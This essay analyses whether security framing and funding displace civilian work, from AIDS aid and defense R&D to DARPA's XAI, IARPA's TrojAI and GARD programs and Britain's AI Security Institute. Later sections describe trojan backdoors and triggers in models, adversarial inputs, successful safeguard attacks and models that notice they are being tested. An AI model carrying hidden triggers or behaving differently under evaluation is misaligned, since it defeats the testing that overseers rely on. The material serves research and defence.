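On January 10, 2000, the UN Security Council spent more than seven hours debating AIDS in Africa. It had never discussed a health issue as a threat to peace and security, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000). Al Gore, the US vice president, chaired the session and called AIDS a global aggressor. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said that AIDS had killed about ten times as many Africans as armed conflict had in the previous year. He argued that the disease threatened political stability by killing teachers and health workers and orphaning millions of children.

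Official spending on AIDS in Africa was then about $165 million a year, and the continent had 4 million new cases annually, while the United States spent $10 billion a year and had 40,000 new cases. Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS program, wanted $1 billion to $3 billion a year. Gore announced that the Clinton administration had asked Congress for $325 million.

In the same month, American intelligence agencies published *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (Noah and Fidas, 2000), which predicted that infectious diseases would endanger American troops abroad and aggravate instability in countries where the United States had interests. It called the link between disease and instability "indirect but real." Its main statistical evidence was a correlation between infant mortality and instability, which does not show that AIDS would bring down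 a government.

In July the Council adopted *Resolution 1308* (2000), which was much narrower than the speeches in January. The Council warned that AIDS, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security." The rest of the resolution dealt mostly with peacekeepers, and the Council asked governments to offer them training, counseling, treatment, and voluntary and confidential testing. The Council expressed interest in further discussion of access to treatment for everyone else, but it committed no money to any of these measures.

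The large sums came later, through two new programs. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools contributions from many donors, began work in January 2002. A year later President Bush announced the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which was to spend $15 billion over five years. By September 2008 the US government was supporting drug treatment for more than 2 million people, up from 155,000 four years earlier. Shiffman's *HIV/AIDS and the rest of the global health agenda* reports that AIDS funding from all sources for low- and middle-income countries rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2005, to $8.3 billion a year.

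### What the security argument added

Some of the people involved give the security argument considerable credit. Mark Dybul, who helped design PEPFAR and later ran it, wrote in the Bush Center's *How HIV, SARS, and Ebola Put Global Health on the Agenda* that the 2000 session helped turn health from a specialist concern into a global one. Andrews interviewed 14 ambassadors, scientists, activists and officials for *PEPFAR*, and concluded that both PEPFAR and the Global Fund grew out of presenting AIDS as a security threat.

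Andrews also describes a less direct effect of security concerns. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the Bush administration worried about the supply and price of ciprofloxacin, the antibiotic that treats anthrax, and this made it easier to discuss the price of AIDS drugs. But Andrews found interviewees partly through other interviewees, which tends to select people who share a view of events. Andrews also attributes Bush's decision to a moral imperative.

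The timing is evidence against the security argument as the main cause. Colin Powell, Bush's first secretary of state, recalled telling the new health secretary that AIDS was a national security matter, and said Bush accepted this immediately. Yet the administration did little at first. By 2002, Christian conservatives such as Senator Jesse Helms had taken up the cause, the singer Bono was lobbying the White House, and generic drugs were making treatment far cheaper. PEPFAR's budget averaged $3 billion a year, about nine times what Gore had requested when the security argument was new.

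The fall in drug prices may have mattered most. In the speech announcing PEPFAR, Bush said that the cost of a year of AIDS drugs had fallen from $12,000 to under $300. Drugs for the 2 million people he promised to treat would have cost $24 billion a year at the old price, more than the program's five-year budget, but under $600 million a year at the new one. He called the plan "a work of mercy" and presented it as a way to make the world better while American troops made it safer.

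Heritage (2023), in *George W. Bush's religious-moral convictions and the legacy of PEPFAR*, takes this language seriously and traces the program to Bush's faith and his alliance with religious conservatives in Congress. Michael Gerson, Bush's speechwriter, also had a personal motive, since he had lost a close friend to AIDS, according to Christianity Today's *When Politics Saved 25 Million Lives*. He and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, were among the program's main advocates in the White House. Rice's support shows how hard it is to separate security motives from humanitarian ones, since a security official can have both.

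PEPFAR's spending is better evidence of its purpose than its supporters' statements. A program that existed mainly for security would probably have favored armies or strategically important countries. Noah and Fidas had worried about the virus spreading through India, China and the former Soviet Union. PEPFAR instead concentrated on the hardest-hit countries of Africa and the Caribbean, and most of its patients were civilians. Its most disputed rules concerned sexual abstinence, which was a priority of religious conservatives, not the military. An assessment published by the Carnegie Council found that conservative Christian views and American economic interests had heavily influenced the program.

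Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton, two scholars of global health politics, have questioned whether AIDS was as clear a case of successful securitization as others think. In *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory*, they treat success as a matter of degree, because some audiences accepted the claim that AIDS was a security threat more than others did, and the people making it usually combined it with other arguments. Rushton's *Framing AIDS* compares presenting the disease as a security problem with two rival approaches, which present it as a problem of development or of human rights.

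The January 2000 debate supports them. Zambia's representative called AIDS a threat to the survival of African nations, which is the language the theory requires. But Namibia's health minister told the Council that AIDS was outside its purview, and the president of the World Bank described AIDS as both a development crisis and a security crisis. There were also few extraordinary measures. White House staff kept the plan for PEPFAR secret to avoid bureaucratic delay, but Congress then passed it as an ordinary bipartisan law.

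The security argument probably helped bring AIDS to the attention of heads of government and gave some officials another reason to support spending. It does not explain why the spending became so large, and there is no good way to estimate how much of the spending it caused. If it caused only a small part, it was also responsible for only a small part of any harm to other health programs.

### Elbe's dilemma

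*Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?*, a 2006 article by the political scientist Stefan Elbe, acknowledges that presenting AIDS as a security issue brings more attention and money to a disease that governments had neglected. Elbe also identifies several dangers. Security language moves the response away from civil society and toward military and intelligence bodies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. It lets governments put soldiers and elites first in line for treatment because they matter most to the state's security. It also makes help depend on the donor's national interest instead of altruism, and portrays the disease as an overwhelming threat when activists are trying to reduce its stigma.

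Elbe concludes that securitization theory cannot settle the dilemma. He hopes that people who know the dangers of security language can use it in ways that reduce them.

Resolution 1308 supports his concern about soldiers, though the Council's request for voluntary and confidential testing respected civil liberties. PEPFAR mostly avoided that bias. The dependence on national interest is harder to judge. AIDS aid shrank after 2010, and in January 2025 the second Trump administration froze PEPFAR. It soon exempted essential medicines, but only about half of the programs had restarted by February, according to the encyclopedia entry *President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief*. But altruism can fade too, and some observers had already blamed "compassion fatigue" after the 2008 financial crisis.

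### Shares and dollars

Critics of AIDS spending often point to its share of health aid. In Rwanda, where 3 percent of people had HIV, donors spent $47 million on AIDS and only $18 million on malaria, the leading cause of illness and death. A Rwandan government report called this "a gross misallocation of resources," according to *'Show me the money'*, a study of US health aid from 1995 to 2019. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* describes a series of articles in which Roger England argued that AIDS received far more health aid worldwide than its share of the global disease burden justified.

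Like the microbiologists' complaint about biodefense, this is an argument about priorities, and it does not show that AIDS took money from anything else. When AIDS's share of spending rises, the share going to something else has to fall, even if every program has more money than before.

Jeremy Shiffman, the political scientist who wrote the editorial on AIDS and the global health agenda, used donor governments' reports to the OECD for his 2008 study *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* According to a summary by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, AIDS rose from about 5 percent of health aid commitments in 1992–1993 to about 30 percent in 2003–2005, while the total grew from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion after inflation. These figures imply that health aid for everything except AIDS roughly tripled, from about $2.6 billion to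 $7.8 billion.

Among donors as a whole, only aid for population programs, mainly family planning, shrank in real terms. Aid for other infectious diseases and for health systems grew, though much more slowly than aid for AIDS. But US funding for health systems fell sharply between 1998 and 2003 as US aid for AIDS surged, according to the Center for Global Development's *HIV/AIDS Response Crowding Out Other Health Initiatives?* (2006).

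The decline in family planning aid may partly reflect abortion politics rather than AIDS spending. Republican presidents since the 1980s have barred American family planning money from foreign organizations that provide or promote abortion, and Bush reinstated this rule in 2001.

Shiffman's totals do not show how fast other health aid would have grown without AIDS. A rough estimate of k is possible if AIDS aid stands in for security spending and all other health aid for civilian work. Health aid grew by 4.6 percent a year in the 1990s and 11.3 percent a year in the 2000s, according to *Evolution and patterns of global health financing 1995–2014*. If the total for 2000 is set at 100, it would have reached 137 in 2007 at the old rate. Of this, AIDS would have received 7 if it had kept a 5 percent share, and everything else 130 (C0). At the new rate, the total reached 212.

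*How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* cites two figures for AIDS's share of health aid in 2007, 23 percent and 47 percent, which come from different data.

| AIDS share in 2007 | AIDS aid | Other health aid | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 49 | 163 | (130 − 163) / (49 − 7) = −0.8 |
| 47% | 100 | 112 | (130 − 112) / (100 − 7) = 0.2 |

Other health programs gained 80 cents for each added AIDS dollar with the lower share and lost 20 cents with the higher one. Both results probably make the effect of AIDS spending on other programs look better than it was. In 2000 governments also adopted the Millennium Development Goals, which covered malaria, tuberculosis and the health of mothers and children, so other health aid would probably have risen above its old trend anyway.

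### Comparing countries

A different approach is to ask whether a country that received more AIDS aid than usual received less for other health problems. Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, did this for 44 countries that had HIV, malaria and tuberculosis as well as weak health systems. Their data covered money that donors had actually paid out between 1991 and 2007. For malaria, tuberculosis, health systems and a remainder called "other," they estimated:

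ln W(j,t) = β₁ ln H(j,t) + β₂ ln[H(t) − H(j,t)] + β₃ ln H(j,t−1) + β₄ ln[H(t−1) − H(j,t−1)] + β₅ ln W(j,t−1) + controls

W(j,t) is the aid that country j received in year t for a disease such as malaria. H(j,t) is its AIDS aid, and H(t) is AIDS aid to all countries. A negative β₁ or β₃ means that more AIDS aid to a country goes with less malaria aid to that country, either in the same year or a year later. β₂ and β₄ measure losses caused by AIDS aid to other countries, and β₅ accounts for programs that last several years. The controls include national income, fixed differences between countries, and changes that affect all countries in a given year.

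Lordan and colleagues found that health systems and malaria lost funding. They detected no loss for tuberculosis or the "other" category, and they found no effect from AIDS aid to other countries. They think tuberculosis didn't lose funding because HIV makes people much more likely to develop it, so donors address the two diseases together.

The loss to health systems was small. A 1 percent rise in a country's AIDS aid was associated with a 0.09 percent fall in its health system aid. For a country receiving $50 million for AIDS and $20 million for its health system, that would mean $500,000 more for AIDS and about $18,000 less for the health system, or less than 4 cents per added AIDS dollar.

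The malaria result is much larger, and hard to believe. A 1 percent rise in AIDS aid was followed the next year by an 11 percent fall in malaria aid, and by a 19 percent fall in the 29 countries with the most malaria. At the 11 percent rate, a country whose AIDS aid doubled would lose more than 99.9 percent of its malaria aid. But malaria was one of the three fastest-growing fields of health aid in the 2000s, along with AIDS and tuberculosis. In all four fields, the estimate for the previous year's AIDS aid is also at least 40 times larger than the estimate for the same year's, which may indicate a mistake in units or scaling. The negative sign is more credible than the size, because the estimate stayed negative when Lordan and colleagues added the burden of each disease to the model.

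In countries where no more than 1 percent of adults had HIV, the losses were no longer statistically significant, which Lordan and colleagues found somewhat reassuring. But the estimates for malaria and health systems were still negative, and a smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect.

| Field | Worldwide aid, early 1990s to 2003–2005 (Shiffman) | When a country's AIDS aid rose, 1991–2007 (Lordan and colleagues) |
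|---|---|---|
| Health systems | Grew slowly | Small loss |
| Malaria | Grew, as part of infectious disease control | Loss a year later, size doubtful |
| Tuberculosis | Grew, as part of infectious disease control | No detectable loss |
| Family planning | Shrank | Not measured separately |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Shiffman measured worldwide totals, which can rise even if countries that receive a lot of AIDS money do worse than others. Lordan and colleagues compared countries after removing the changes that all of them shared in a given year. If AIDS had persuaded donors to spend more on health everywhere, their method would have removed most of that increase. It is therefore better at detecting losses in particular countries than at showing whether health aid as a whole grew.

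When one issue gains money, its neighbors can also fare very differently from each other. Suppose donors give a country $10 million for AIDS, $30 million for malaria and $60 million for clinics. Alarm about AIDS then raises the total from $100 million to $160 million, of which AIDS receives $75 million, malaria $35 million and clinics $50 million. Malaria has gained $5 million and clinics have lost a sixth of their money, but if nothing would have changed otherwise, k is only 5 / 65, or about 0.08. A shared institution can produce a gain like malaria's, and the Global Fund was set up to pay for malaria and tuberculosis as well as AIDS.

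Some diseases received so little aid that there was almost none to cut. Between 2000 and 2022, donors gave $112.4 billion for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections but only $8.3 billion for all noncommunicable diseases, including heart disease, diabetes and mental illness, according to *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*.

Aid trends after 2010 are evidence against the idea that AIDS had mainly been taking money from other diseases. AIDS aid shrank by 1.4 percent a year between 2010 and 2016, which should have left more for everything else. Instead, growth in total health aid slowed from 11.3 percent a year to 1.8 percent. The financial crisis had strained donors' budgets by then, so some of the slowdown would have happened anyway.

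## Defense research spending and civilian science

A government that wants more research needs researchers, who take years to train, whereas a donor who wants to spend more on AIDS can buy more drugs within months. Armed forces have paid for science on a large scale for decades, so defense research shows what happens before the supply of researchers can grow. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), 50 to 70 percent of American federal research spending went to Pentagon projects during the Cold War.

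Economists have concluded that companies spend more of their own money on research when defense research grows. This seems to conflict with another of their conclusions, that defense money raises researchers' pay and makes everyone else's projects more expensive.

### Does private research follow defense money?

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, tested the first conclusion with data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and separate data on French firms. In both datasets, they compared companies' spending on research and development (R&D) with the government funding the same industry or firm had received earlier.

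Simply comparing government and company R&D spending would be misleading, because governments often support industries that are already doing well, so company spending could rise after government spending even if neither affected the other. Moretti and colleagues needed changes in government funding that had little to do with an industry's prospects, so they used defense R&D, which depends heavily on wars and foreign threats. They predicted how much of it each industry would receive and used the predicted changes as an instrumental variable.

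Suppose aerospace usually gets 40 percent of a country's defense R&D spending and textiles get 1 percent. If a foreign crisis raises the total by $1 billion, the predicted increase is $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles, regardless of how either industry is doing. If aerospace companies then increase their own research spending much faster than textile companies do, the defense money is a likely cause.

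On average, a 10 percent increase in government-funded R&D raised privately funded R&D by 5 to 6 percent. Private R&D also rose in the same industry in other countries, and the extra research made companies more productive.

The value of k this implies depends on how much the government and companies were each spending at the start. If the government spends $100 million on an industry's R&D and companies spend $400 million, a 10 percent increase in government funding is $10 million, and at the lower estimate companies add 5 percent, or $20 million. If private R&D counts as the civilian side, k is −2. If the government spends $400 million and companies spend $100 million, the same percentages give increases of $40 million and $5 million, and k is about −0.13.

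This is strong evidence against the claim that defense research generally drives out private research. It is weaker evidence about civilian safety work, because research counts as private based on who pays for it, whatever its purpose. If a company spends its own money on missile guidance in the hope of winning the next contract, that spending counts as crowding in. Companies also tend to follow government funding with their own when they expect to sell something, and an AI company has less to gain from publishing a careful account of how its model fails.

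Losses in other industries are harder to detect with this method. If aerospace hires engineers away from carmakers, research in the car industry may fall, and comparing the two industries would then overstate the effect of defense money. Foreign crises also bring orders for equipment, and companies may be responding partly to those orders rather than to the research money.

### Higher pay for the same researchers

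Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, started from the fact that most R&D spending goes to salaries. If the number of scientists barely responds to pay, a larger research budget mostly gives existing scientists a raise. Using American survey data, Goolsbee found that government R&D significantly raised scientists' and engineers' wages, especially those of physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defense.

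Forbes ASAP reports that the data covered 1968 to 1994 and that pay also rose for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, saw no such increase, so a general boom in engineering is an unlikely explanation. The growing computer industry must have raised electrical engineers' pay as well, though.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of government R&D spending may be 30 to 50 percent too high. A program that seems to have produced $150 million of additional research might have produced only $100 million, with the rest going to higher pay. Companies with no government contract also have to match the higher salaries, so they get less research for the same money.

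The two studies are compatible because Moretti and colleagues' main estimate measures companies' research spending in dollars, which can rise even when they do less research. Suppose government funding rises by 10 percent and companies respond by spending 5.5 percent more. They do about 2.4 percent more research if its cost rises by 3 percent, but 1.4 percent less if its cost rises by 7 percent.

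### Why scarcity decides the result

How much civilian research suffers depends on how many new people higher pay attracts. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, written here as ε, which is the percentage increase in the number of researchers for each 1 percent increase in pay. In a simple market where all spending goes on salaries and every employer pays the same:

new pay = old pay × (new total spending / old total spending)^(1 / (1 + ε))

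Suppose civilian programs have $100 million and security programs have $20 million. At $200,000 per researcher, the civilian programs employ 500 researchers and the security programs employ 100. The security budget then rises to $60 million while the civilian budget stays the same.

| Elasticity (ε) | New salary | Civilian researchers | Security researchers | k in dollars | k in researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
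| 0 (nobody new enters) | $267,000 | 375 | 225 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | $231,000 | 433 | 260 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 3 | $215,000 | 465 | 279 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited supply | $200,000 | 500 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

As with the health departments that planned for smallpox, measuring k in dollars misses the loss of staff. In the top row, every researcher the security programs gain is one the civilian programs lose. Charities could respond by doubling the civilian budget and win some researchers back with higher pay, but the two sides would still be dividing the same 600 people.

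In AI safety, the first year of a security program probably looks like one of the upper rows, since few people can test the most capable models, but later years could look more like the lower rows. Goolsbee accepts that research subsidies can draw more people into scientific careers, but considers raising everyone's pay a roundabout way to do it. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, raises the alternative of paying for training. A defense agency adds to the supply of researchers when it funds graduate students, whereas hiring experienced staff only increases demand.

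The model also assumes that the two kinds of researcher do different work. If the security programs pay for research that anyone can read and use, some of the 125 people who moved in the top row may in effect still be doing civilian safety work. In the United States, whether such research is open depends largely on a rule from 1985.

### The 1985 rule on open research

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from universities. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The study concluded in 1982 that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication.

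President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers "fundamental research," meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The products of such research are to "remain unrestricted" as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the agency must classify it, and before awarding a grant the agency must consider whether classification is needed. Agencies may restrict unclassified work only if a statute provides for it.

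Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone after almost a decade of argument. The directive mainly prevents officials who feel uneasy about a paper from asking for a delay or a few deletions. They must either classify the project, which is slow and drives away many academics, or leave it alone. The exception for statutes is important, though, because Congress can still regulate the work itself, as it did for dangerous pathogens.

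Export controls give universities another reason to refuse secrecy. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that technology arising from fundamental research is exempt from the controls on civilian technology with military uses if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no security or proprietary restrictions. A professor who lets a sponsor block publication can therefore lose the exemption, and the university might then need a license before a foreign student could work on the project.

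The Pentagon has its own version of the rule in guidance from August 2025, which Johnson (2025) summarizes in *Agency News*. All research in the Pentagon's basic research budget counts as fundamental, along with applied research on university campuses, unless specific controls are required. Program managers should avoid publication reviews and unnecessary security vetting. The stated reason is that restrictions could deprive the military of new ideas and access to the best scientists.

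The directive excludes industrial development and product design, so it offers little protection to work on a company's commercial AI model. Pentagon projects closer to a finished weapon also count as fundamental research only if officials decide they should.

### Explainable AI

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the Pentagon, began its Explainable AI program (XAI) in May 2017 because the best-performing AI systems, such as deep neural networks, were also the hardest to understand. An intelligence analyst might receive a recommendation to investigate certain activity without an explanation, or an operator might send out an autonomous vehicle without knowing when it was likely to fail.

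*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes 11 teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. The University of California, Berkeley, led one team, whose partners included Boston University and the University of Amsterdam. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. The four-year program ended in 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

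The evaluation plan required tests on people. Different groups of users would do a task with a system that gave full, partial, or no explanations, while a control group used an ordinary system. The teams would measure whether the explanations improved users' decisions and whether users could predict what the system would do next. They also had to check whether users trusted the system to the right degree, since a convincing explanation can make people trust a system that is wrong.

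Charles River Analytics, working with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University, looked inside the systems for concepts that a person would recognize. It then added or removed each concept to see how the output changed. For instance, if a network recognizes trucks, a researcher could remove the wheels from pictures of trucks and see whether the network still recognizes them.

The company and its partners published some unflattering results. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report that many systems trained by trial and error seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle. They also found that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI system worked and often held on to them. Both findings would be useful to a hospital or a school.

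Other publications included *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a long review of earlier research on explanation with a bibliography anyone could use. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a survey of the field, noted that some work in DARPA's presentations was still unpublished, though the program had another year to run. It also observed that XAI was largely about explaining particular decisions. Such explanations can help a user judge one recommendation, but they reveal less about what a system will pursue in a new situation, a central question in alignment research.

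### Hidden triggers and deceptive inputs

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019, began work on it in 2020, and extended it in 2022. The program aimed to find "trojans," hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a model. For example, a model might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small yellow square, which it mistakes for speed limit signs. Ordinary testing would miss the fault unless a test picture happened to contain the square.

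The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to find trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the model, without running it. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the hidden behavior, such as a small patch that makes the model read almost any stop sign as a speed limit sign. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the program's competitions.

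Universities including Purdue, Indiana, Boston University and the University of California, San Diego did much of the work, alongside companies and research institutes such as SRI International. The standards agency NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories handled testing. IARPA released datasets, and NIST ran a public leaderboard for detection methods. Outside researchers took part less than IARPA had hoped, although the datasets helped some of them develop new methods.

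The program's most useful discovery for civilian safety was unplanned. Models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning a false shortcut from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and report that some of the program's methods can help find and fix AI safety flaws. This counts against the Center for AI Policy's fear that a security body will overlook malfunctions, at least when an attack and a malfunction leave similar traces in a model.

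But the program did not solve the problem. Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and nobody could remove a trojan and be certain the model was clean. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The open datasets are therefore more useful for studying how detection works than for defending the models most people now use.

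DARPA's GARD program (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) dealt with the related problem of inputs altered to fool a model. For example, a patterned sticker might stop a camera system from recognizing the object it is on. The companies and universities that worked on the program released free software that others could use to attack and test their own models.

Later programs have ranged from general research to military testing. DARPA's AI Quantified aims to develop mathematical guarantees of what a model can do, and IARPA's BENGAL studies bias and false statements in language models. SABER, another DARPA program, is for testing AI in battlefield systems against attack. Researchers could publish a general method from any of these programs, but a list of weaknesses in a working weapon would likely be classified.

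### How much of this is civilian safety work?

It is easier to show that XAI and TrojAI were open than that they served civilian purposes. DARPA wanted XAI to help soldiers and analysts, and IARPA wanted TrojAI to protect the intelligence agencies. Civilians share some of these needs. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organizations get models from outside suppliers and cannot see how they were trained. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model has the same problem.

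Other civilian problems fall outside both programs. A method for finding planted triggers does not protect a teenager who gets dangerous dieting advice from a chatbot working as designed. It is also only a partial model for detecting deception that arises during training, because TrojAI's testers planted the triggers and knew which models contained them, whereas nobody can supply such labels for a deceptive model if its developers do not know it is deceptive.

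Whether civilian safety research gains from a defense program depends on what the program's researchers would otherwise have done and how much of their work is useful outside defense. Suppose a program employs 50 people, of whom 20 would have worked on civilian safety anyway and 30 would have worked on something unrelated, such as speech recognition. If half of the program's work is useful for civilian safety, the field has the equivalent of 25 researchers instead of 20. If only a fifth is useful, the field has the equivalent of 10 and is worse off, even if the program publishes every result.

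No one has made this calculation for XAI or TrojAI. Gunning and Aha mention that explainability research was already growing and that academic conferences were holding workshops on it, so some of the XAI researchers would probably have studied the subject without DARPA. The case for a gain is stronger for TrojAI's datasets, because building large collections of deliberately sabotaged models is expensive and brings a university group little academic credit.

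### Open papers and restricted partners

NSDD-189 is still in force, but it mainly protects what researchers publish. The government has been tightening the rules on whom they may work with. From fiscal 2026, the Department of War (the Pentagon) may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with any institution on its list of foreign security concerns. In January 2026 it also barred research awards to listed Chinese military companies and ordered more spot checks, according to *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW-Funded Research*. It plans automated vetting and continuous monitoring where practical.

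That summer the Pentagon told 30 American academic institutions to review their foreign ties, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). To remain eligible for federal research money, they had to complete audits by August 31 and end what the Department of War called "problematic partnerships." Mayer Brown describes a rejected proposal in Congress that would have gone further by making universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers even after they left.

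These measures have a reasonable purpose, since a listed military institute could learn a great deal from working with an American laboratory before any results are published. Like the pathogen rules, they could also affect people they do not formally exclude. A university may drop a lawful partnership to avoid an investigation, and foreign students may choose another country. Fewer researchers would then be available at any given salary, and every program would have to compete harder for them.

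The administration seems to recognize part of the problem. The White House science strategy that Nextgov describes calls for automated vetting of research proposals, but also directs agencies to recruit "top-tier global talent" in fields important to national security. Only a year earlier, the president had tried to impose a $100,000 fee on the H-1B visas that many foreign engineers use, which a court later overturned.

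## Britain's AI Safety Institute after it became the AI Security Institute

DARPA and IARPA ran security programs that also produced research civilians could use, whereas Britain gave a security name to an existing civilian institute. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park. Its staff test advanced AI models, often before companies release them, and study how to make models safer. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI), but it stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and kept testing models. Comparing its work before and after that date gives some idea of what the new name changed.

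### What ministers said would change

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on issues such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute would also assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces.

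Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change." Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. A good deal of evidence supports this. The UK government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, put both safety and security in scope. The institute was also working with security bodies before the name change. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists it as a partner in that laboratory in November 2024, along with the intelligence agency GCHQ and the same defense laboratory.

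Kyle's account is less accurate about bias. According to the technology news site eWeek, the institute's stated goal in 2023 was to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2024 the institute published its first findings, including that models could produce biased outcomes. Few of its staff may ever have worked on bias, but ministers did remove it from the remit.

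In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the department would deal with bias through other programs, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government had launched that program in October 2023 with up to £400,000, about 0.6 percent of what AISI received in 2025–26. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

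Ministers kept loss of control in the institute's remit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. He had also told the institute to test models from any country, and said the government would share those results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

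### Budget, staff and research areas

| Date | Budget | Staff | Research areas named at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | £100 million already promised to the taskforce that became the institute | | Safety and security, from bias and misinformation to loss of control |
| February 2025 | | Largest government team of its kind, according to Kyle | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child abuse images, loss of control |
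| June 2025 | £240 million in the government's spending review | | |
| October 2025 | £66 million for 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30 | | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse, autonomous systems |
| May 2026 | £360 million in total government backing | About 100 employees | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation of people, models that notice they are being tested |
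| October 2026 | An additional £120 million | | Testing, research and technical standards |

The annual budgets come from DSIT (2025), and the spending review figure comes from Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Lloyd gave Parliament the October 2025 list of research areas in *AI Security Institute* (2025). The £360 million figure comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It must cover several years, since the annual budget was about £60 million.

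The institute received no extra money at first after it was renamed. Eight months later, DSIT planned to cut its annual budget by 9 percent, from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million, and then hold it level through 2029–30 to "maintain current operations." If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the 2029–30 budget will buy about 16 percent less than the 2025–26 budget did. Over the same period, DSIT planned to increase funding by 13 percent for UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, and to more than double it for ARIA, an agency that backs ambitious research.

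This fits poorly with the theory that security language mobilizes resources. The institute had a new security name, but the same department gave ordinary science a better settlement. The new name may have prevented a deeper cut to AISI, though nothing in DSIT's figures suggests that ministers were considering one.

Money was probably not the institute's main constraint. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year. Paying 100 people the maximum would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget. The New York Times reports that many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The institute has also lost its chief scientist. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said that the institute's work had depended on access to talent, which the government needed to protect.

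AISI is unlikely to cause the kind of wage inflation that Goolsbee found in American defense research, because its limit on pay prevents it from outbidding the companies. It could still draw people away from universities, where salaries are often lower. According to its website, its technical staff, now more than 100, include people from the University of Oxford, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring someone from a company's product team adds to the number of people working on safety, but hiring an alignment researcher from Oxford may not.

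### What the institute published

The institute keeps a lot of its research private, so counting publications would be a misleading measure of what its staff do. But the subjects it has published on can show whether whole areas of work disappeared.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Tests of hacking skills, from 2023 | Longer simulated attacks, comparisons of open and closed models |
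| Chemical and biological misuse | Tests on PhD-level science questions | More science tests, including help for non-experts with laboratory work |
| Safeguards | Successful attacks on every model tested | Further attacks, with results shared with the developers |
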